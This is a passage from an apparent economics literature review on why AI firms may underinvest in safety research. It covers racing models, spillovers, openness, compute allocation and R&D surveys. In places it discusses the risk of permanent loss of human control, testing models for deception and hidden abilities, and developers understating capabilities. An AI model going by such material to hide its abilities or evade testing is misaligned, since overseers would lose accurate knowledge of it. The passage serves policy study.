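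Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Trout expected this to be the AI industry's main problem but concluded that competition matters at least as much. AI companies are racing for a market that their investors expect to be enormous, so they spend heavily on whatever research promises the greatest advantage soonest. For a start-up that loses money and has to show investors rapid growth, falling behind is a more pressing danger than a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen.

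Competition also makes it harder to recover a fixed upfront cost. Suppose a safety method costs 90 to develop and saves 1 on every unit sold, in a market of 300 units. A monopolist would save 300, so it develops the method. Three equal firms would save 100 each, so each still has reason to develop it, but if all three do so separately, they spend 270 on work the industry needed done only once. Five equal firms would save only 60 each, so none develops the method, although it would save the industry 300.

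Spillovers weaken the incentive further. If rivals can copy the method at once, its developer gains no lead, and any firm that expects another to do the work is better off waiting. Trout suspects that exploratory safety research suffers from both problems. Studies of other industries find that ideas such as algorithms spread between firms more easily than other assets do. Some branches of safety research are also very young. By his account, the close study of circuits inside neural networks began in earnest only about 2020, so a lot of basic research remains to be done.

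Trout's evidence that companies neglect disasters is weaker than his theory. He points to reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the models. He also cites OpenAI's decision to disband its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time of the pledge to that problem. These cases fit his explanation, but a company that thought the danger was far off might have acted the same way. Studies of pollution don't settle the matter either. One found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it, and Trout considers this literature too sparse for confident conclusions.

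The American nuclear industry is better evidence for his view. A 1975 law required nuclear plant operators to help pay for each other's largest accidents, so each had a direct stake in the others' safety. Yet they set up an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Sharing the losses was apparently not enough to make them act before a disaster.

### The reply that an aligned product sells better

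An optimist can reply that customers pay for alignment because they want assistants that follow instructions, so AI companies will fund alignment research for the same reason carmakers fund research on brakes.

Tsoy's model supports this reply for errors that cost the buyer money. In the model, a provider gains from preventing accidents even in a market where it pays for none of them, and firms that do pay for accidents compete to prevent more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a real example of safety work that benefits the provider.

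The reply is weaker when customers cannot tell an aligned model from one that only looks aligned. If a model does its work well and passes every audit they know how to run, they have no reason to pay extra for one that is actually aligned. The economic studies that Trout reviews find that firms take less care, relative to what would be best for society, when buyers can see less of a product's safety. He thinks ordinary users can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well, because hallucination scores and reviews are easy to find. A business that builds a model into its operations finds it much harder to predict what could go wrong.

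However, customers can rely on others to check whether a model is aligned, as most airline passengers rely on experts to certify aircraft. If a government institute or standards body could tell which models were aligned, buyers might follow its judgement, and a government alarmed by early failures might ban the rest. The disagreement then depends on whether misalignment causes small, visible problems before it does serious damage, and whether outsiders can test for it in time. If both are true, commercial pressure would address much more of the problem than Trout allows. But a company would get no warning from its sales if a dangerous model behaved well until it did serious damage.

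Even where the reply is right, a company can pay for plenty of alignment research and still keep the results secret. In Tsoy's model, firms spend so much on safety partly because each firm's training helps nobody else.

### Safety knowledge that accumulates

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that research adds to each month and that lowers the danger from then on. This captures how research might reduce a danger that grows over time, unlike a model of a chatbot that upsets a customer today or of a single project with a fixed cost.

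The model has one laboratory, which divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. At what Gan calls full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. As in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts. The danger is a permanent loss of human control, and its level in any month is

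danger = (danger of having a model this capable + danger of each further gain × pace of gains) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S rises by about 0.69, all later danger halves.

At full speed S grows by 0.086 a month, so by month 18 the danger is about a fifth of what it would be without any safety knowledge. If the laboratory gave safety research a constant 15 percent of its computing power, the danger would be about an eighth. The improvement is modest because Gan assumes that half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated computing power, since a laboratory learns by studying the models it has in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only a fifth.

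Gan finds that, under the baseline assumptions, the computing power given to safety research should be highest near the start, relative to the amount used to serve customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come.

Gan then asks what a regulator could achieve if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise receive over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If the laboratory moved the computing power for that service into safety research, with more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research would lower the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

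These are also scenario figures, not estimates. The 75 percent and the judgement that sets how productive safety research is both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan reads the example as implying that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent, and sets the model's rate of learning to match. The fall to 51 percent therefore partly reflects that judgement. The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date as models become more capable, and that the danger ends once the laboratory reaches the final level. If methods that work on today's models failed on much stronger ones, early research would be worth less.

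Whether capabilities research or customers should give up the computing power is a closer question than the small difference between the rules suggests. Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays better service for customers. In Gan's baseline, capabilities research is the better source of extra computing power if customers would receive less than 63.5 percent of the total after the 18 months. The answer also changes if capabilities research starts with more than about 64 percent of the total. In one leading laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capabilities research should give up the computing power.

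The laboratory in this model does what the regulator chooses, so the model cannot predict what a company would spend. A companion paper deals with competing laboratories. This model's results can still be compared with what companies do. Gan reports that safety used about 6 percent of research computing power at Anthropic in one week of 2026, and cites Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who called for AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use.

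### What society would pay

Judging whether firms spend too little on safety requires an estimate of how much should be spent. The economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 how much should be spent to reduce the risk from AI. Gan places that work among growth models in which society gives up consumption to be safer. In such models, spending is at the right level when the last dollar spent on safety reduces the risk by just enough to be worth a dollar of lost consumption. Gan also notes that Jones closes by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI, should fund safety research.

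The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Removing a 1 in 1,000 chance is then worth about $10,000 to each of them, or $3 trillion to a country of 300 million. Suppose also that AI poses a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to everyone in the country, and that each extra $100 billion of safety research removes 63 percent of the remaining risk. The first dollar of research is then worth $30 to the country, and additional research is worth more than it costs until spending reaches about $340 billion.

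Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would be destroyed in the same catastrophe. Removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of that is worth $1 billion to its shareholders, so the first dollar of research is worth one cent to them. The company's staff and owners would die too, but if 10,000 of them each valued the reduction in risk at $10,000, that would add only $100 million. On these figures, the company has no reason to pay for any of this research, however well it is run. It would need another motive, such as customers who demand safety, a law, or concern for other people.

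The benchmark depends heavily on the size of the risk and on how much research reduces it. If money did little to reduce the risk, the right amount could be zero even for society as a whole. In some earlier growth models, including one by Jones, a society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption means less to people who already have plenty. Gan instead finds that safety should come early, partly because Gan's model gives customers' services equal weight at every date and partly because the danger in its scenario ends after 18 months.

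### Who receives the knowledge

The results of each of these models depend heavily on its assumption about who can use a safety finding. In Tsoy's main model, the provider's safety training reaches every firm that buys access, and a firm's own training reaches nobody else. Tsoy also considers markets with several providers, but no provider learns from another's safety research.

Suppose instead that the five travel agencies could use each other's safety data as easily as their own. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to this case, with β equal to 1 and a provider that contributes almost nothing. It sets the amount each firm collects in secret at 100.

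| Arrangement | Data each firm can use | Data all five collect in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its data secret | 100 | 500 |
| Firms share everything, each pays only for what it collects | 65 | 65 |
| Firms share everything and agree to maximise joint profit | 146 | 146 |

If firms share data without agreeing on who pays for it, every firm becomes less safe, because collecting data no longer gives a firm a lead over its rivals. Total spending also falls by 87 percent, since the five firms no longer each collect the same data. If the firms share data and agree on who pays, they end up safer than under secrecy for less than a third of the cost.

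Trout expects too little safety research partly because he assumes that findings leak. A laboratory that could keep its findings secret would avoid that problem, but its rivals would be less safe. The laboratory would still have little reason to work on rare disasters, because secrecy lets it keep the income from a finding, and preventing a disaster that mostly harms other people brings in almost none.

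Gan models a single laboratory that receives all the knowledge it produces and is the only source of danger. Suppose instead that the danger in that scenario came equally from two laboratories. If one of them cut its share by as much as Gan's rule does but kept its findings secret, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 65 percent. It would fall to 51 percent only if the other laboratory used the findings too.

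## Models of when a lab shares what it knows with rivals

A lab that keeps a safety finding to itself remains exposed to its rivals' mistakes, so it has a selfish reason to share the finding. It also has reasons to keep it secret. The models below weigh these reasons and differ mostly in how rivals would respond to sharing.

### Openness about safety and openness about code

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked which kinds of openness would be good for the world in the long run. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their work, and OpenAI had recently launched with openness in its name. Bostrom considered scientific findings and source code separately from safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because a lab can be open about some of these and closed about others.

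Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness, partly because outsiders may have more to add to safety work than to capabilities work. A team soon learns whether its system can do a task, but it gets much less objective feedback on whether the system is safe. It can therefore stay over-optimistic about safety for longer, and outsiders can correct this. Outsiders may also be more willing than the developer to work on safety, because it is a public good. Bostrom offered these points as speculation. He added that outsiders might dilute the focus of an exceptionally altruistic team, though most teams will believe they are exceptional in this way.

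He was more worried about openness in science and code, because it makes developers more alike. If every lab has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more labs will be close to the front. A leader with a narrow lead cannot pause, since a less careful rival may overtake it while it spends six months building and testing a control mechanism. It also cannot accept a handicap for the sake of safety. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a lab with a long lead can use the safe one and stay ahead. Having more labs near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

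Both arguments depend on timing. Findings that a lab publishes long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then anyway, so a lab could publish now and stop later. But a lab that can stop later has not committed itself to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom valued that commitment because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety.

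A general move towards openness could also cause safety work to fall behind capabilities work. Bostrom expected safety researchers to publish much of their work anyway, so opening everything else would mostly speed up capabilities. Labs that build on the same code may also share its flaws. A shared alignment method could spread an unnoticed fault in the same way, so calling such sharing "unambiguously good" may be slightly too strong.

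### What the owner gains and loses

In the earlier example of three laboratories, one has a method that cuts a laboratory's risk from 10 percent to 5. Sharing it with both rivals raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 77 percent to 86 percent. But the owner loses a selling point, since it can no longer claim to have the only models that customers can trust. Its rivals may also release new models sooner, because the method can settle their doubts about them.

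Suppose the owner cares only about its own market value, which a catastrophe would wipe out. It gains from sharing if the fraction of its value that it gives up is less than

1 − (chance of safety if it keeps the method) ÷ (chance of safety if it shares)

The owner would share the method only if doing so reduced its value by less than 1 − 0.770 ÷ 0.857, or about 10 percent. If each laboratory's initial risk were 1 percent, that threshold would fall to about 1 percent. A company that thinks catastrophe is unlikely therefore needs only a small commercial reason to keep the method secret, even though the catastrophe would harm billions of other people.

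Sharing benefits the owner less if rivals relax once they have the method. If their risk falls to 7 percent instead of 5, the owner will accept a cost of only about 6 percent. If they relax until their risk is back at 10 percent, the owner gains nothing by sharing.

In the more pessimistic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers who expect a large advantage from arriving first race however big the shared catastrophe would be. If that is right, the owner cannot count on fear to slow its rivals down. But this might make sharing more attractive, since the rivals will take the risk anyway and the owner would prefer them to use a better method.

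### Rivals who take more risk

A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it is a standard objection to giving rivals safety methods.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

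Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e ÷ μ. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now more dangerous, which costs it ε ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

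With three teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With two teams, it would be 25 percent. If enmity among the three teams were 0.5, they would take every precaution.

The same reasoning applies if all three teams receive an alignment method that adds 0.2 to the probability that a system is safe, whatever else the team does. The balance now fixes the total, including the 0.2, at 0.5, so each team cuts its own precautions from 0.5 to 0.3 and goes faster. This cancels the entire gain whenever the method adds no more safety than the teams were already providing for themselves. If the method added 0.7, the teams would cut their own precautions to zero, and safety would rise to 0.7.

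Suppose instead that the method makes every precaution 20 percent more effective. A team is more tempted to cut corners, because a safer system is a more valuable prize. But dropping a precaution now also reduces safety by 20 percent more than before. The two changes cancel, so the teams keep their precautions at 0.5 and total safety rises to 0.6. A filter that blocks dangerous outputs however carelessly the lab trained the model is closer to the first kind of method, while a tool that finds more faults in each hour of testing is closer to the second.

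Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when computing power gets cheaper. Labs in their model buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, and a lab's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's performance. In each lab,

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

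Safety here means the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1 against one. The exponents α and β set how strongly each kind of work responds to extra computing power. The exponent θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable, one form of alignment tax.

When the labs are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose a lab doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies safety by 2^α, but the higher performance divides it by 2^(βθ). If α and β are both one half and θ is 1.5, the odds of a safe outcome fall by 16 percent. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19 percent. If safety got easier as systems improved, perhaps because customers would buy only safe ones, θ would be negative and cheaper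 computing power would always make a disaster less likely.

That condition applies to a price cut that helps capabilities as well as safety, so it describes pure alignment methods less well than methods that raise both. A pure alignment method would raise A and leave B unchanged. Take two labs with α, β and θ all equal to one half, each starting with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, and assume that a lab loses only the prize if a disaster happens. Doubling A would improve the odds to 8 to 1 if the labs kept the same amounts of computing power on safety and performance. But solving the equations shows that each lab would spend 23 percent less on safety and 28 percent more on performance. This would cancel about a third of the gain, leaving the odds at about 6.6 to 1.

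The labs in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* offset a similar fraction of the safety gain through a different mechanism. If safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their original pace. But because the danger is lower, a month's delay reduces it by less, so the labs raise the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe ends up at 66 percent.

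Sharing a method therefore brings less benefit if rivals relax their precautions in response, but the benefit does not necessarily disappear. In the first model, it disappears only if the method replaces precautions that the teams would otherwise take. In the second model, a method makes things worse if it also advances capabilities and the difficulty of making systems safe rises quickly enough as they improve.

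### Why labs race

In Gan's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to give to capabilities research, while the share for safety stays fixed. The more capabilities research a lab does, the sooner it reaches the end of the dangerous period, which lasts 18 months when all three put half their computing power into capabilities. If a rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that maximizes their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent.

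Two things explain the difference. First, the labs compete for a commercial prize that one of them wins. Each of the three labs has a one in three chance when they are level, but a lab that is a year ahead of the other two has a 55 percent chance. Second, a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three companies, but when a lab chooses its pace, it ignores the losses it imposes on the others.

Gan measures these forces by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before the labs will accept it. Danger here is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Under a common rule, the labs accept the delay if it removes 0.25 percent, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab accepts only if the delay removes 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 again makes up for the later profits, 0.5 comes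 from the danger the lab ignores, and 7.5 comes from the contest.

The 7.5 rests on an assumption, not a measurement, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The ranking of the two forces also depends on the order in which they are removed and on the chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 75 percent, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the labs have started to count the ignored danger closes only 39 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, the contest explains less than half of the gap on average.

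### If every lab published its capabilities findings

Gan then supposes that every lab publishes all its capabilities findings immediately, so that all three work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research then speeds up everyone's progress equally. This cannot improve its own chance of winning the prize, so the contest disappears. The lab also stops ignoring part of the danger, because its research changes the danger and the date for the whole industry in the same proportion. It therefore weighs all of the danger against its own impatience, as the common rule does.

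The labs then slow to the pace of the common rule and use about 0.06 percent of their computing power for research. If the contest were removed but the labs kept their findings separate, they would slow slightly less, and the period would last 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe.

Arrow worried about weak incentives to do research, but in Gan's model this is an advantage because capabilities research is dangerous. Gan's labs slow down partly because they cannot keep a lead. The model leaves out what customers lose by waiting several years for better systems.

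### Private capabilities and public alignment

Many people who worry about AI risk would recommend nearly the reverse. A LessWrong post, *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, sets out this view for governments, on the expectation that they will take over the race from companies. In its example, the United States has a better way of detecting deceptive outputs. If officials classify the method, the United States gains a temporary edge in safety while its adversaries keep using less safe systems. If they publish it, the adversaries become safer and the United States keeps its lead, because the method does not help anyone train a more powerful model. Publishing might also attract researchers, who generally prefer jobs where they can publish.

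In response to the objection that some methods improve both alignment and capabilities, the post argues that methods lie on a spectrum, with interpretability tools, evaluation benchmarks, monitoring systems and the results of adversarial testing mostly at the alignment end. For mixed methods, it suggests that a government could remove the details that help capabilities, even if others could then reproduce less of the work. Where that is impossible, the post argues that the government should accept losing a little of its lead, because otherwise everyone would develop alignment methods in isolation. According to the post, agencies probably wouldn't share this work voluntarily, so it calls for legal mandates, an independent authority to decide what counts as alignment, and international inspections like those for nuclear material.

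The post's argument is strongest when the owner of a method has little to lose by publishing it, but the post overstates how often that is true. It claims that alignment methods don't help anyone build better products, which is hard to reconcile with customers' demand for models that follow instructions. An owner that classified a method would still become safer, which matters if the owner is one of the dangerous developers, but the post assumes that the risk of losing control would stay the same. It also doesn't consider that adversaries might use the extra safety to go faster, which in the models above would usually reduce the benefit of publishing without eliminating it.

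Gan's model contradicts the post on capabilities but not on alignment. In the scenario where all findings are public, Gan assumes that every lab has the same safety knowledge. The model therefore doesn't support publishing training methods while hiding safety work.

Gan's result on capabilities weakens as real releases depart from its benchmark of immediate, complete publication. If a lab delays publication, each month of head start raises its odds of beating a rival by about 8 percent. Keeping research private gives a lab a reason to speed up again, and a policy of publishing within one country would need to limit foreign access. Gan does not claim that immediate, complete publication would be self-enforcing.

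The model also assumes that labs choose one research share and keep it throughout, so they cannot respond as a rival pulls ahead. They cannot change their safety effort either, and revenue from customers during the period doesn't count towards their profits. Computing power grows at a set rate whatever they do, and safety research gains nothing from that growth.

The assumption that safety effort is fixed matters most here, because the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the opposite result when teams can cut that effort. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3. Publishing capabilities findings would narrow the lead and so lower safety, and perfectly equal teams would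 take no precautions. Teams with identical knowledge can still win by cutting safety effort in that model, whereas in Gan's model they cannot get ahead.

The disagreement is largely about whether labs that publish everything could still get ahead of each other. Real labs could, because some have far more computing power than others and any of them could shorten its safety tests. Partial openness might also bring more labs to the front, as Bostrom feared. In Gan's model with separate findings, the period takes about 28 months with two labs, 18 with three and less than 15 with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent, even though Gan assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's danger at any given pace.

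Jensen and colleagues also find reasons to protect a lead. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the weaker lab catch up makes both cut corners, and a subsidy does more for safety if it goes to the more productive lab. They also describe a model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader shares technology with a laggard on condition that the laggard leaves the race. The leader has a reason to offer this if the laggard is not too close behind. Sharing capabilities this way reduces competition, whereas publishing them may increase it.

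The post is about rival states. For them, keeping capabilities private looks safer, because nobody can make all of them publish. Gan's result is more relevant to a few companies under one government that could make them publish everything and keep the findings from leaking abroad.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A lab can also reveal how capable its models are without revealing how it made them. Armstrong and colleagues found that this can make disaster more likely. In the earlier example with three teams, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability and about 63 percent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but teams that know they are close together take more risk.

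In that model each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and keep adjusting their speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race in the only equilibrium of the kind the paper focuses on. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and firms hold back until the threshold catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

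Restraint works partly because each firm can see a rival speeding up and respond. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys the result some fixed time later. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Hiding capabilities is therefore harmful in this model even if nobody could have copied them.

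The model also complicates the argument about risk compensation. Faster safety progress tends to favour restraint, because firms can keep pace with the threshold and still improve their products. A lower risk of disaster above the threshold favours racing. An alignment finding could have either effect, depending on whether it lets labs build stronger systems safely or only makes it less dangerous to build systems they don't yet know how to control. Even with very fast safety progress, both firms may race if each expects the other to, so they could share a finding and still race.

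## What firms and researchers say in surveys and interviews

Economists have asked research managers in other industries how well they can keep an innovation to themselves. Most of the answers fall between two extremes assumed in some of the models above, that a laboratory can keep its findings secret for as long as it likes and that rivals copy them at once.

### How industrial firms protect their research

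In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing. They asked what was typical of each manager's industry, because people might not want to disclose their own company's practices. Managers rated six ways of protecting the competitive advantage an innovation brings, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They gave separate ratings for process innovations (new ways of making something) and product innovations (new things to sell).

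In 1994 Wesley Cohen, Nelson and John Walsh put a similar question to 1,478 industrial research laboratories. They asked each laboratory for what share of its own innovations each method had given effective protection, and published the results in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000).

| Method of protection | Levin and colleagues, processes (1 to 7) | Same survey, products (1 to 7) | Cohen and colleagues, processes | Cohen and colleagues, products |
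|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, to stop copying | 3.52 | 4.33 | 23% | 35% |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 | 38% | 53% |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 | not asked | not asked |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 | 31% | 43% |
| Manufacturing capacity | not asked | not asked | 43% | 46% |

The learning curve is the fall in a firm's costs as it gains experience. Complementary assets are the things a firm needs besides an invention to make money from it, such as sales, service and manufacturing. A large AI developer's chips and existing customers are also complementary assets.

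The two scales cannot be converted into each other, but the rankings can be compared. Patents came last for processes in both surveys. For products they came last in the 1994 survey and second to last in the earlier one. Drug companies were among the exceptions, rating product patents 6.5 out of 7, while computer makers rated them 3.4.

Managers in the earlier survey rated secrecy more effective than patents for protecting processes, but less effective for products. Levin and colleagues thought this was because a company wants customers to know about and buy a new product, which lets rivals buy it and take it apart, while a new process can stay inside the factory. Consistent with this, managers rated reverse engineering a better way to learn about a rival's products (4.83) than its processes (4.07).

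A training method is a process in this sense, because customers see a model's answers but not the method that produced them. Much alignment research is similar. A company can sell a model to everyone without disclosing how it trained the model to lie less or how it tested the model internally for deception. This protection is incomplete, since rivals can question the model and study its answers, and a company that releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) reveals more.

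The 1994 figures weaken the contrast between products and processes, because laboratories found secrecy effective for about half of their product innovations and about half of their process innovations. This may be partly because a company can hide a product until it goes on sale, which would not make training methods any harder to hide.

So the surveys support the first step of the claim about secrecy, that a capabilities finding earns its owner money while it stays secret. They also suggest that a company could hide an alignment finding about as easily as a capabilities finding. But managers were rating ways to protect a competitive advantage. An alignment finding may not bring one, and the surveys didn't examine whether it does.

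### How long the protection lasts

Levin and colleagues also asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. For a typical unpatented process, the median answer was a year or less in 74 of 129 industries. For a major unpatented process, it was a year or less in only 22 industries and between one and three years in 84.

In the earlier example of a finding that stays useful for 36 months, a one-year delay would reduce its lifetime value by 22 percent. The loss from secrecy for an ordinary improvement is therefore probably well below the two thirds in the static examples, but it could approach two thirds for a major one.

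Copying also costs money. In 119 of 127 industries, the median estimate of the cost of copying a typical unpatented process was more than a quarter of what the innovator had spent, and in 76 of them it was more than half. This is some evidence against models in which a rival gets a finding for free. It only partly supports Trout's worry about free-riding, because a firm that waits for others to do the research still has to pay a good share of the cost.

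These estimates concern innovations that competitors want to copy. The survey did not cover how long competitors take to copy something that brings in no customers, such as an alignment method meant to prevent rare disasters.

Managers thought that a firm learned most about a rival's process by doing its own research (4.76) or by taking a licence (4.58). Hiring the rival's research staff scored 4.02 on average, but 5.1 in a group of 43 industries, where it was the best method. AI probably belongs in that group, since its researchers often change employers and can carry a method in their heads. Secrecy works much better in some industries than others. In another grouping, it scored only 2.8 for protecting processes in 38 of the 130 industries, where no other form of protection worked very well either.

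These survey results are noisy. Levin and colleagues acknowledged that a seven-point scale has no objective anchor, so two managers who see the same facts may give different scores, and managers within an industry often disagreed. The sample excluded companies without publicly traded shares, so it included few start-ups. Both surveys covered manufacturing and are decades old. Their broad rankings are still useful, because they held up when Levin and colleagues weighted the answers differently, but there is no reason to expect the exact scores to carry over to AI.

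### Whether AI researchers want more safety research

In several surveys, the research group AI Impacts has asked researchers with papers at leading AI conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports on the late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About 70 percent of those who answered this question chose "more" or "much more", compared with 69 percent in 2022 and 49 percent in 2016.

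It is tempting to read this as the profession's verdict that companies underinvest in safety, but the answers are weak evidence of that.

The question measures opinion relative to current spending, which each respondent has to guess, so two researchers who want the same amount can give opposite answers. If both think 5 percent of AI research spending should go to safety, one who believes the current figure is 2 percent will answer "more", and one who believes it is 8 percent will answer "less". The rise since 2016 is similarly hard to interpret, because spending may have fallen further behind the danger, or researchers may simply have come to think the danger was greater.

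Respondents also did not have to give anything up, just as most people would like more spent on schools if nobody mentions taxes. Wanting safety research to have higher priority doesn't show whether another dollar spent on it would be worth more than a dollar to society. A better question would give each researcher a fixed budget and ask how much they would move from capabilities to safety.

Even if there is a shortfall, spillovers might not be the cause. Companies might underestimate the danger or be unable to find enough qualified people. The question was also about society, so some respondents may have been thinking of governments and universities.

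Most of the people AI Impacts surveys work on parts of AI other than safety, and their work could well get less priority if safety got more. The common objection that researchers tend to favour funding for their own field therefore has less force here.

### Which safety research looks worth funding

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked a more concrete question. They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, the experts rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

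- Importance: solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional, targeted money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The product of the two average ratings, at most 25, is what O'Brien and colleagues call an area's promise.

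Of the 53 experts, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. Six of the ten most promising areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on detecting a model's hidden or unmeasured abilities had the most raters, 16, and averaged 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Experts considered some other problems important but too big for $10 million. Controlling access to AI systems averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and work on drawing out the knowledge stored in a model averaged 4.25 and 3.25.

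The ranking is fragile. Research on forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with a promise score of 21.25, but only three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5. If a fourth person had given it a 3, it would have tied for fourth. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas that had too few ratings and describe their results as directional.

Asking about a specific sum of money makes this survey more informative than asking only about priority. If the experts are right, some projects costing $10 million would make real progress against disasters costing $10 billion, and nobody has fully funded them. Such a project would justify its cost if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one such disaster. But experts who agree that solving a research area would "significantly" reduce a risk, and that $10 million would bring "significant" progress, have not estimated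 that chance.

O'Brien and colleagues go further and call evaluations of dangerous capabilities underfunded relative to their importance. The ratings don't establish this, because they didn't ask the experts what companies or governments already spend, though five of the 31 experts who favoured this kind of work volunteered that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. The experts may also have favoured their own fields, since the survey mostly went to people who had published in the listed areas, and each was asked to rate only areas within their expertise. The answers were anonymous, so this can't be checked.

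O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can have a reason to understate what its model can do, to meet regulatory standards. They suggest that companies may therefore invest too little in finding hidden abilities, although Anthropic and others do some of this work. This problem is different from spillovers, because a test that finds a dangerous ability may delay the developer's own product, so the private return can be negative even if no rival ever learns the method.

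Some of the work the experts favoured might also advance capabilities. One respondent worried that progress in forecasting new abilities would be offset by the capability advances it made possible.

### Crash data as a competitive asset

When economists argue that firms underinvest in safety research, they often assume that a firm cannot keep the benefits to itself. Self-driving car companies seem to be a counterexample. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of such companies who worked daily with data on crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees regarded knowledge of how to make the cars safe as private knowledge that gave their company a competitive edge, not as something to share for the public good.

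The data are valuable because crashes are rare and varied. Sandhaus and colleagues cite research in which a measure of how many objects a car's detection software finds fell to 12.8 percent when the training data had too few unusual situations. Collecting and preparing records of such situations takes a lot of work. Sharing the records also gives away clues to the machine-learning models and infrastructure that the company uses to improve safety. The interviewees described sharing as politically fraught even between teams in the same company.

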